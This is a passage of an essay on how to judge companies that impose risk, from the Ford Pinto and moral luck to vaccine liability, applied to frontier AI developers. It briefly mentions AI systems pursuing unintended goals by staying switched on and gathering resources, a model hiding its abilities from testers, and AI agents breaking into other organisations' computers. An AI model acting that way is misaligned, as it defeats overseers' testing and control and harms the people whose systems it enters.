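The Ford Pinto case shows how much that question can change an old verdict. Ford launched the small, cheap car in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush it. In the popular version, Ford knew the tank would burst, calculated that paying for burned customers would cost less than a repair of $11 per car, and chose not to make the repair.

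The calculation is real. Mother Jones (1977) published it from an internal Ford memo:

| | Quantity | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars and light trucks to change | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million (cost)** |

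A magazine blamed the Pinto for at least 500 deaths. In February 1978, a California jury awarded $128 million over a crash that killed the driver of a 1972 Pinto and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger. That June, Ford announced a recall of 1.5 million Pintos, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017).

The law professor Gary Schwartz rebutted this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo did not concern rear-end collisions, and it covered the whole American car industry rather than the Pinto alone, as the 12.5 million vehicles in the table suggest. The $200,000 was an estimate of what a death cost society, taken from the regulator's work, not a forecast of what Ford would pay a victim's family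 in court.

Schwartz also argued for a lower death toll. The regulator had counted 27 people who died when Pintos caught fire after a rear impact, but some of them might have died in another car too. Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on the road in the mid-1970s and had 1.9% of fatal accidents involving fire, but they accounted for 4.1% of deaths from fires in rear-end crashes. WardsAuto, a trade publication, admitted that it had repeated an inaccuracy about exploding Pintos after a Ford manager pointed it to Schwartz's article. The popular story also persisted among scholars. Nine years after Schwartz, MacCoun wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford had rejected an eleven-dollar change to each Pinto on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

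Several facts available before the verdict still count against Ford. Ford's own crash tests had shown that a rear impact at about 21 miles per hour could puncture the tank. The Californian appeal court that upheld the judgment against Ford in 1981 found that improvements costing $15.30 a car would have kept the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) write that the courts recognised a pattern of callous disregard for public safety, although the trial judge had cut the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million. The general danger was also known. William Haddon, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, listed government-sponsored studies in its *Status Report* (1973) showing that fuel tanks failed in crashes at moderate speeds, including a 1968 study reporting that car fires killed more people each year than commercial air crashes.

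Ford could reply that no federal rule on rear impacts yet applied to the Pinto and that other small cars had similar tanks. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide after three young women burned to death in a Pinto. According to the Cato Institute account, prosecutors should never have brought the case. Even the value of stricter rules was hard to establish afterwards. Estimates of the lives saved by the later federal standard, which cost about $9 a car, range from 400 a year to none.

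The remaining charge is that the company knew of a specific weakness, had a cheap way to reduce it, and sold the car unchanged to people who didn't know. This is serious, though less so than choosing to burn hundreds of customers to save money. It is also more useful against an AI developer, because a critic can make it before any disaster. The critic would need to show that a model failed a test, that an affordable safeguard existed, and that the developer decided to release the model without it.

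### Punishing the calculation

Many people concluded from the Pinto memo that a decent company doesn't put a price on life. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how jurors treat companies that do. Almost 500 jury-eligible adults read versions of a car accident case that differed in whether and how the manufacturer had weighed the cost of a safety measure against its benefits. Even a sound analysis didn't protect the company, and doing one made punitive damages more frequent. Jurors also punished the company more heavily when it had used the higher values of life that government agencies use, apparently because they took the larger number as a starting point for the award. The article opens with a real case from 1999, in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors, partly because the company had done such an analysis of fuel fires.

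The Ford memo's arithmetic shows why this is perverse. If the memo had priced a death at just under $700,000 instead of $200,000, with everything else unchanged, the benefits would have matched the cost. A company that places a higher value on its customers' lives will find more safety measures worth buying, yet Viscusi's jurors would penalise it for that higher value whenever an accident still happened.

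*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the damages they awarded depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi) found that state judges were less prone to these errors than jurors. Jurors did especially badly with accidents that were improbable but very costly, which is how many AI developers would describe the catastrophes they worry about.

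Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* rejects an earlier attempt by Viscusi and a co-author to use hindsight bias to show that juries are bad at setting punitive damages. Exxon, which was fighting a huge punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded part of the wider programme of mock-jury research to which Viscusi contributed, and the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that research in 2008 because of that funding. The experiments may also have missed a reasonable objection from the jurors, that a company should not decide by itself how much danger strangers bear, however accurate its calculations.

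Still, the Pinto case is not a good reason to condemn executives for estimating a risk. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that humanity will be destroyed sounds shocking, but an executive who refused to estimate the chance would be no safer to have in charge. People should ask what Amodei did after making the estimate.

### Two companies, one gamble

People who have corrected for both biases may still feel that a company whose gamble killed people is worse than one whose identical gamble did not. Philosophers call this problem moral luck: how much a person is blamed depends partly on things outside his control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave it its modern form in papers from 1976. Nagel's example is a lorry driver who neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he is guilty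 only of poor maintenance. He is equally careless in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child appears.

Suppose two chemical companies, Alder and Birch, each store poisonous gas beside a town. They have identical tanks, inspectors and evidence, and each tank has a 5% chance of a leak that would kill 1,000 people. Only Birch's tank leaks.

On one view, associated with Immanuel Kant, only the decision counts. Alder and Birch made the same decision, so they deserve the same blame. Defenders of this view have to explain why nearly everyone is angrier with Birch. One explanation is that a leak usually suggests carelessness, though it can't here because the companies are assumed to have been equally careful. Another, from Michael Zimmerman's *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), is that Birch is to blame for more things than Alder, including 1,000 deaths, but is no more blameworthy.

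Other philosophers think results matter in themselves. Birch killed 1,000 people and Alder killed nobody, and judging them the same seems to ignore the victims. This view also fits the law, which punishes murder more severely than attempted murder and makes Birch, but not Alder, pay compensation. Its weakness is that Alder's moral record then depends on whether a weld happened to hold.

The dispute affects how harshly to judge Birch much more than whether Alder did wrong. If a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people was unreasonable, Alder acted wrongly on the first view and is still at fault on the second, as the driver with bad brakes is. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps because the gas was needed to purify the town's water, neither company is at fault on the first view. Results then matter mainly for what Birch should do and feel. Williams thought that even a blameless driver who kills a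 child should feel what he called agent-regret, which a bystander wouldn't feel.

Whether we judge decisions or results matters little for tobacco, because cigarette makers knew that people were already dying and so weren't gambling on the outcome. A frontier AI developer is closer to the position of Alder and Birch before anyone knows which tank will leak. Even before any catastrophe, someone who thinks that only decisions count can judge the developer, and someone who thinks that results count can give at least a provisional verdict.

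### Whether success could vindicate the gamble

Williams's best-known example raises the opposite possibility, that a good result might justify a choice that looked wrong when someone made it. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his wife and children to live on a Pacific island, hoping to become a great artist. The painter can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams thinks that if he paints masterpieces, he will have a justification he couldn't have had when he left, but that he will have none if he turns out to be mediocre. If he is injured on the voyage and never paints, it remains unsettled whether his choice was justified, because the failure had nothing to do with his project.

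An AI executive might hope for the same vindication. If advanced AI cures cancer and nobody dies in a catastrophe, people will probably remember its developers as visionaries and the warnings of 2026 as hysterical. People likewise judged Baron and Hershey's gambler wiser when he won his $300, although the odds he accepted were the same whether he won or lost.

Williams's argument does not fully support this hope. He accepted that a successful Gauguin might still be unable to justify himself to the family he had left. Nagel replied that in that case success shaped Gauguin's feelings about his life but did not justify him morally. It also matters whether the outcome depended on the painter's talent or on an accident during the voyage. A company can take some credit if AI turns out to be safe because the company solved the problem of controlling it. If the problem was always easier than anyone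 feared, the company was lucky, and its decision to go ahead was no better than if the problem had been hard.

A justification that depends on success can't help anyone decide beforehand. Gauguin's wife could fairly have said that he had no right to assume he was a genius. A government deciding whether to allow a training run can consider only the odds, the safeguards and the alternatives. A bad enough outcome may also leave nobody alive to hear the company admit that it was wrong.

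### The excuse that nothing has happened yet

AI developers and their supporters can use this research to argue that critics who reason from past companies may be too harsh, because hindsight makes those companies look more reckless than they were. That argument is fair in the case of the Pinto. But the same research undermines another common defence of AI developers, that their products have been in use for years without a catastrophe. An outcome doesn't prove whether the decision behind it was good or bad, and that includes the lack of a catastrophe so far.

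Kamin and Rachlinski point out that their findings could mean that the students at the hearing underestimated the chance of a flood because no flood had happened, rather than that the students at the trial overestimated it. They call this a possible "foresight bias". Their experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, but the people now judging AI are in the position of the students at the hearing.

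A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone thought the yearly chance of a catastrophe was equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of four years without one is about 66% (0.9⁴) at the higher rate and 96% (0.99⁴) at the lower. After four such years, this person should raise the probability that the lower rate is correct from 50% to only 59%. Even 59% is too high, because most of those who fear a catastrophe expect it from systems more capable than the ones released so far.

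People tend to draw too much comfort from a lucky escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants rated a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this to taking comfort from having survived the first shot in Russian roulette.

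When OpenAI says that its agent reached Australian health statistics but no personal records, investigators should find out what kept the agent away from the records. The incident is mildly reassuring if a safeguard stopped it, but if the agent never looked for them, the outcome is very little evidence of what the next agent will do.

### Warnings that came to nothing

The list of famous precedents also leaves out companies whose dangers never materialised. In 1977 the US Congress required a warning on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the rats' tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to humans, and Congress dropped the warning in 2000. The makers of saccharin kept selling it after the warning and turned out to be right, but articles about AI developers don't cite them as a precedent.

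This omission makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 1,000 companies receive an internal warning about a product and 50 of the products turn out to be deadly. The other 950 warnings, or 95%, were false alarms. A historian who studies only the 50 disasters will find an ignored warning in every file and may conclude that ignoring warnings leads to disaster. To estimate how often disaster follows a warning, the historian would also need to count the 950 false alarms.

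Some of those companies may still have acted wrongly. A company that ignored a credible 5% chance of killing its customers is in the same position as Alder, and its good luck doesn't excuse it. The missing cases show that a warning is weak evidence that harm will follow, but they don't justify disregarding one.

False alarms may also be rarer than this imaginary example suggests. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called needless regulation and judged only four, including saccharin, to be real false alarms. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still debating it. But the list was drawn from dangers that somebody had regulated or proposed to regulate, so it leaves out the many warnings that never got beyond a company's files.

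Extinction is missing from the record for a different reason. Anyone alive to study the history of technology will find that no invention has wiped out humanity, whether humanity was safe all along or narrowly survived several times. To learn how often warnings like those about AI come true, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

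## Whether a risk wrongs people before anyone is hurt

Philosophers usually use Russian roulette to argue that a risk can wrong someone it never hurts. The example answers a company that might argue nobody has a serious complaint against it because it has not yet caused a catastrophe. In Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. He suffers no injury or fear, but the man has clearly wronged him. A bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, a court could punish him, and no amount of enjoyment would justify what he did.

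Risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Some of it has to be permissible, since anyone who drives to work or makes toast slightly raises a neighbour's chance of dying. Philosophers disagree about what separates the driver from someone who plays Russian roulette on another person, and therefore about which of them an AI developer resembles.

### Expected harm

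One approach is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability and compare the result with the expected benefits, as Learned Hand's formula does for negligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this to an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Releasing it would kill 8,000 people on average. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone has died yet, so under this approach a developer can act wrongly on the day of release.

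Häggström takes the figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give absurd results. If the loss includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can mean trillions of expected deaths, so avoiding every such risk would rule out even crossing a street.

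The expected-harm approach also ignores who bears the risk. It would allow someone to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger if enough spectators enjoyed it, and a developer to risk other people's lives if the promised benefits were large enough.

### A right not to be put at risk

Other philosophers think the man with the revolver violates the stranger's right not to be put at risk. Robert Nozick, Judith Jarvis Thomson and David McCarthy all worked on this idea and had to deal with the objection that such a right would forbid driving, mining and running trains. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

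Smith describes two cases that count against the obvious repair, which is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The stranger's chance of dying is now one in 600,000, but the man is still not permitted to do it for fun. In the second case, which is McCarthy's, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who each have a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those two figures would rule out the pond and allow the river, although the chance that the river poisons somebody is about 63%. An AI model that gives slight help to many would-be poisoners is like the chemical in the river, since each person's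 risk may be tiny even if somebody will probably die.

McCarthy's own solution is to drop the threshold. Every risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement, just as a dying man may take a stranger's medicine without permission. This justifies the risks that ambulances impose, but it also implies that wanting toast is a good enough reason to override a neighbour's rights, which makes those rights look weak. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Sune Holm examines thresholds and also the idea that anyone who infringes a right owes compensation. He concludes that the right can't be defended unless somebody works out which level of risk matters morally.

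Smith thinks the difference lies in whether the harm would need a special explanation. If a randomly chosen revolver goes off, the loaded chamber came up, and there is nothing more to explain. If a toaster kills the neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as a frayed wire or a dead smoke alarm. The same distinction applies to AI developers. If a terrorist got past several well-tested safeguards, investigators would ask what had failed. But if a company lost control of a system that it had never known how to control, the loss would need no special explanation.

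Having few victims does not excuse a developer under any version of this right. The developer needs to show that the risk is very small, that it has a strong reason for imposing the risk, or, on Smith's view, that a disaster would happen only if something abnormal occurred.

### Lost options, fair exchange and complaints

John Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing a risk as a loss of freedom. Suppose somebody buries a landmine on one of the two paths a woman can take to the village. She always takes the other, so the mine never hurts her, but she has one safe path instead of two. On this view, AI developers may already have taken from everyone the option of living without this danger, and unlike the woman, people have no safe alternative left. But ordinary activities, such as a neighbour using a toaster, also make life a little less safe, so Oberdiek still has to say which losses people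 must put up with. According to a review of his book in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he looks for the answer in principles that people could agree on.

Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This explains well why driving is acceptable, since drivers endanger one another about equally and all of them get to travel. An AI developer endangers billions of people who can't endanger it in return, so it would have to show that they share fairly in the gains. Free chatbots and better medicines would count towards that, but the exchange looks lopsided when the founders make billions. By Hansson's standard, a developer could violate people's right not to be exposed to risk without ever injuring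 anyone.

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act. T. M. Scanlon developed this theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and his followers disagree about what a person's complaint should be based on. Some base it on how things turn out for each person. Air travel is a problem for them, because a falling plane will sooner or later kill somebody on the ground, and that death is much worse than any passenger's inconvenience at taking the train instead. Scanlon originally answered that people can demand reasonable precautions but not an end to flying. In a 2015 article, Johann Frick defended basing complaints on each person's prospects beforehand. Almost everyone can accept a minute chance of being hit by a plane in return for cheap travel. Frick's approach has more trouble with the river, since a small benefit to each of the million people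 might outweigh each one's tiny risk, even though somebody will probably suffer.

This disagreement matters for a moderately large AI disaster. If a misused model has a 1% chance of killing a million people out of 8 billion, each person's risk of dying from it is about one in 800,000. Someone who judges the risk by each person's prospects may find that acceptable, while someone who judges it by results will focus on the million deaths. The two approaches differ much less over extinction, because everyone bears the full risk and everyone dies if it happens.

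### The evidence for a catastrophe

All of these theories need some idea of how likely the harm is. Tobacco companies could get one from counted deaths, as in the 1954 study of smokers. Nobody can count deaths from an AI catastrophe, so the evidence consists of theoretical arguments, early incidents and expert judgment.

In Häggström's summary of the theory, machines could become far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, perhaps soon. Unless developers succeed in giving such a machine the goals they intend, it may have quite different ones, and a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and acquires resources. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, make parts of this argument more believable, though breaking into a server falls far short of taking over the world.

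The survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites is the fourth that Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run since 2016. They collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a full account. Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues and got 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake. In one question, they asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was about 18%. The median was twice the figure from a year earlier in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covered 2,778 researchers.

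A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, according to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He concludes that the experts can't agree on anything, so outsiders have little to go on. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried.

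The survey has ordinary weaknesses too. About 90% of those invited didn't reply, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Wording also affects the answers a great deal. The median forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date moved to 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. If two similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart, a median of 10% for extinction or something like it can't be very precise. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered an earlier round and regretted it, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen.

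Other studies covered different dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. But a $100 billion loss counted as a catastrophe, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The tournament's superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events, put it at about 0.4%.

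Nobody has a record of accurate predictions about human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of this risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but neither method works for AI. Forecasters are left with opinion, which is very hard to test. If a catastrophe happens, there may be no survivors to check the forecasts. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe this year, another gives 0.01%, and none happens, the usual scoring rule gives them penalties of 0.0001 and 0.00000001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost no evidence of who knows more.

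### If the danger is negligible

Some experts think the danger is hardly worth estimating. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, says in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026) that the arguments "don't really hold water" and that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. The article also describes a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards.

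If these sceptics are right, the comparison with tobacco fails because AI developers aren't exposing anyone to a comparable danger, and the finer differences between AI and tobacco don't matter much. A critic could still complain about scams and deepfakes, but those would warrant the same kind of judgment as an ordinary company's faulty product.

But unreliable estimates don't show that the danger is negligible, because if nobody knows the probability, nobody knows that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor give a further argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people will keep control of it by the usual means, such as audits, access limits and monitoring. This is a real reason to think the risk is low. Slow adoption and agents that reliably stay within their limits would support their argument, and the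 break-ins of 2026 count somewhat against it.

A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates of the risk depend on restrictions, and a company can't use those estimates to argue against restrictions.

### The taxi and the bridge

In Häggström's main example, a passenger is riding in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing all four of them. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman in August 2025, when Altman was about to release GPT-5.

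Häggström himself lists three differences: the probability of harm is known for the taxi but not for AI, the stakes are vastly greater for AI, and the driver asks his passengers' permission first. He thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. That is clearly true of the third, but more doubtful for the first two.

An unknown probability could be much higher than 1%, which calls for caution, but it could also be much lower. Häggström puts the current risk from AI well into double digits, but he is judging AI development as a whole. It doesn't follow that GPT-5 alone carried a 1% risk, and a critic who uses the taxi analogy against a particular release needs some evidence about that release.

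Putting more people in the taxi does not make the bargain worse for any one of them, since each still has a 1% chance of dying. But the benefit to each could be greater, because AI might offer much more than five minutes. A person with 40 years left to live loses about five months of expected life to a 1% chance of immediate death, so a medical advance that added a year might be worth the risk. The greater stakes weaken Häggström's argument in this way, but they also strengthen it, because extinction, unlike a taxi crash, would not leave the rest of the world intact.

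The driver's offer gets worse when it is repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving 35 of them (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). The risks are probably not fully independent, since models from the same company have much in common, but a developer that judges each release on its own can still run a total risk it would not have accepted all at once.

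### How much evidence should make a company hold back

A company doesn't need proof of danger before it has to take precautions. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false, because leaving is easy and staying could kill them. The evidence needed therefore depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Even at the $200,000 per life in Ford's memo, the death of 8 billion people would be a loss of $1.6 quadrillion, so a safeguard that removed a one-in-100,000 chance of it would be worth $16 billion. A company therefore needs very little evidence before it should pay for outside testing or better security. It would need much more before it had to give up advanced AI for good, because people could also die whom new medicines would have saved.

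*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, similarly argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest ways of reducing a risk, so the principle doesn't automatically lead to a ban.

Häggström goes further and says that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small. The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced a similar demand, because some of them had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead with the first test in July 1945. A 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model was probably not yet able to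 replicate itself and gather resources, but that the risk needed more research.

The physicists could calculate how fast a fireball would lose heat, whereas AI developers mostly have to rely on tests. Häggström explains why those tests can't yet support a confident claim of safety. No test can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. Testing also requires using the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

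A company's evidence of safety should grow with its models' capabilities. Asking it to prove that its product will never cause a disaster would be unreasonable, since nobody could prove that about even a simple product like a toaster. But if the models improve faster than the tests, the company has less reason each year to believe that it is safe to continue, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### A company that states its own odds

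Some developers can't easily dispute the probability, because their own staff have given public estimates. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10% in September 2026, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", compared with about a 17% chance of death in one round of Russian roulette.

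Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Regulators would not approve such an aircraft, because they expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment rather than a result of engineering tests, as Boeing's would be.

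Hubinger's estimate still matters to what Anthropic should do. A man who points a gun at someone and pulls the trigger, believing it is probably loaded, is to blame even if it turns out to be empty. Similarly, an executive who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster and carries on as if there were none is acting badly given what he believes, whatever the true figure. Anthropic also can't dismiss Hubinger's view as a stray opinion, because assessing this danger is part of his job.

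A company's own risk estimate can raise the standard of care it must meet but can't lower it, because leaders who dismiss a danger without looking into it are still negligent. If a low estimate did lower the standard, the most careless companies would have the lightest duties.

Amodei's best reply is that his 25% is the chance of AI in general going badly, not the chance that Anthropic will cause it. This is a fair point about the arithmetic. If the danger would be 25% without Anthropic and 24% with it, the company is reducing the risk and the comparison with roulette is wrong. If the danger would be 20% without Anthropic and 25% with it, the company is adding five percentage points, more than twice Aaronson's limit for the whole of AI development. The published estimates don't include the risk if Anthropic stopped, and an executive who relies on this reply should be willing to state that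 number and give his reasons.

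## Dangerous but valuable products: medicines and vaccines

A company that adds to a danger may still be justified if its product does enough good. Unlike cigarette makers, who could point to very little good, drug companies can point to a lot, and most people accept that they sell medicines they know will injure some patients. AI developers would like the public to see them the same way, since they promise new treatments and faster science. Whether the public should do so depends on what makes it permissible to sell a dangerous medicine.

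### Unavoidably unsafe products

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under its section 402A, published in 1965, the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was, a rule known as strict liability. Comment k, a note to the section, exempts "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody can yet make safe for their ordinary use. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* gives the full text.

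The comment's main example is the Pasteur treatment for rabies. The vaccine fairly often caused serious harm, but rabies itself "invariably leads to a dreadful death", so selling and using the vaccine was fully justified. The exception applies only if the company prepares the product properly and supplies directions and warnings, and if the risk is reasonable given the product's usefulness. The comment also covers experimental drugs whose safety nobody can yet assure, if the experience so far justifies selling them.

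An AI developer could try to use that last provision by arguing that nobody knows how to make a frontier model completely safe, and that experience so far supports selling one. But the word "unavoidably" limits the excuse. If another three months of testing would have revealed a danger, the company could have avoided it by waiting.

The risk of the rabies vaccine is also unusually easy to justify, because the patient will almost certainly die without it, gets the benefit as well as the risk, and can refuse. Few of the people AI might endanger are in that position.

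Courts have not given the exception to every medicine. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a vaccine is not unavoidably unsafe just because it is a vaccine, and that courts must decide case by case. The majority allowed the exception for Wyeth's whooping cough vaccine, but one judge, Andrew Douglas, dissented on that point. Similarly, an AI developer can't excuse a particular model by saying that AI in general is useful.

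In *Generic Product Risks*, the law professor Joseph Page rejected the exception and argued for strict liability even when the danger comes from a product's design or nature rather than a manufacturing mistake. One attraction of this view is that a child paralysed by a useful vaccine otherwise bears the loss from a product that benefits everyone else. The child may deserve compensation even if the company was right to sell the vaccine.

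### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. In April 1955, after a very large field trial showed that the vaccine worked, the US government licensed it almost immediately under political pressure. Five companies distributed about five million doses in two weeks. Some of the vaccine made by one of these companies, Cutter Laboratories in California, still contained live virus.

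About 120,000 contaminated doses of Cutter's polio vaccine went mostly to young schoolchildren, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. At least 220,000 people were exposed to the virus, including 100,000 who had only shared a home with a vaccinated child. The vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. *Historical Vaccine Concerns*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, attributes just over 250 cases of polio to Cutter, whereas *The Cutter Incident* (Fitzpatrick, 2006) gives 40,000. The larger figure probably includes mild infections, which were far more common than paralysis.

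In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of vaccine researcher Paul Offit's history, Treanor (2006) lists several reasons live virus remained in the vaccine. The manufacturers did not fully understand how to kill the virus, and their tests often missed survivors. One of the three strains in the vaccine was extremely virulent. A seemingly trivial switch to glass filters at one stage of production had enormous consequences. Cutter had followed the official guidelines and released only batches that passed the recommended tests.

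The field trial could not have revealed the problem, because it used vaccine made by other companies. A trial provides evidence about the specific product tested, as it was made at the time. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they test one version of a model and then retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen its restrictions before customers use it.

The families of two children who caught polio from the vaccine, Anne Gottsdanker and James Phipps, sued Cutter. The jurors explained their verdict in a written statement, which appears in the California Court of Appeal's *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). They found that Cutter "was not negligent either directly or by inference", but that it had broken an implied warranty (a promise the law reads into a sale) that the vaccine was fit for use. They awarded the families $147,300. Time's *Cutter in Court* reports that they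 voted 10 to 2 that Cutter was not negligent and 11 to 1 for damages, while protesting that the law of warranty was "extremely harsh".

Cutter told the appeal court that this kind of liability would hold back new medicines. The judges replied that the argument might have merit if a vaccine had merely failed to protect someone, but had little weight when the vaccine had caused the disease it was meant to prevent. They added that the legislature could create an exemption if new medicines needed one. Comment k would not have helped Cutter either, because its vaccine contained live virus and so was not properly prepared.

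Unlike the tobacco verdict, which combined blame with the duty to pay, the Cutter jury decided that Cutter should pay even though it did not think the company had behaved badly. An AI developer could likewise owe money to the victims of an accident that it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

### The bargain of 1986

Offit argues, convincingly in Treanor's opinion, that the Cutter case set a strict liability precedent that almost destroyed the American vaccine industry. Companies also faced lawsuits over vaccines they had made correctly. Eight-month-old Anita Reyes developed paralytic polio in 1970, about two weeks after swallowing a vaccine that contained weakened live virus by design. Her father won *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* because Wyeth had not warned her parents of the danger.

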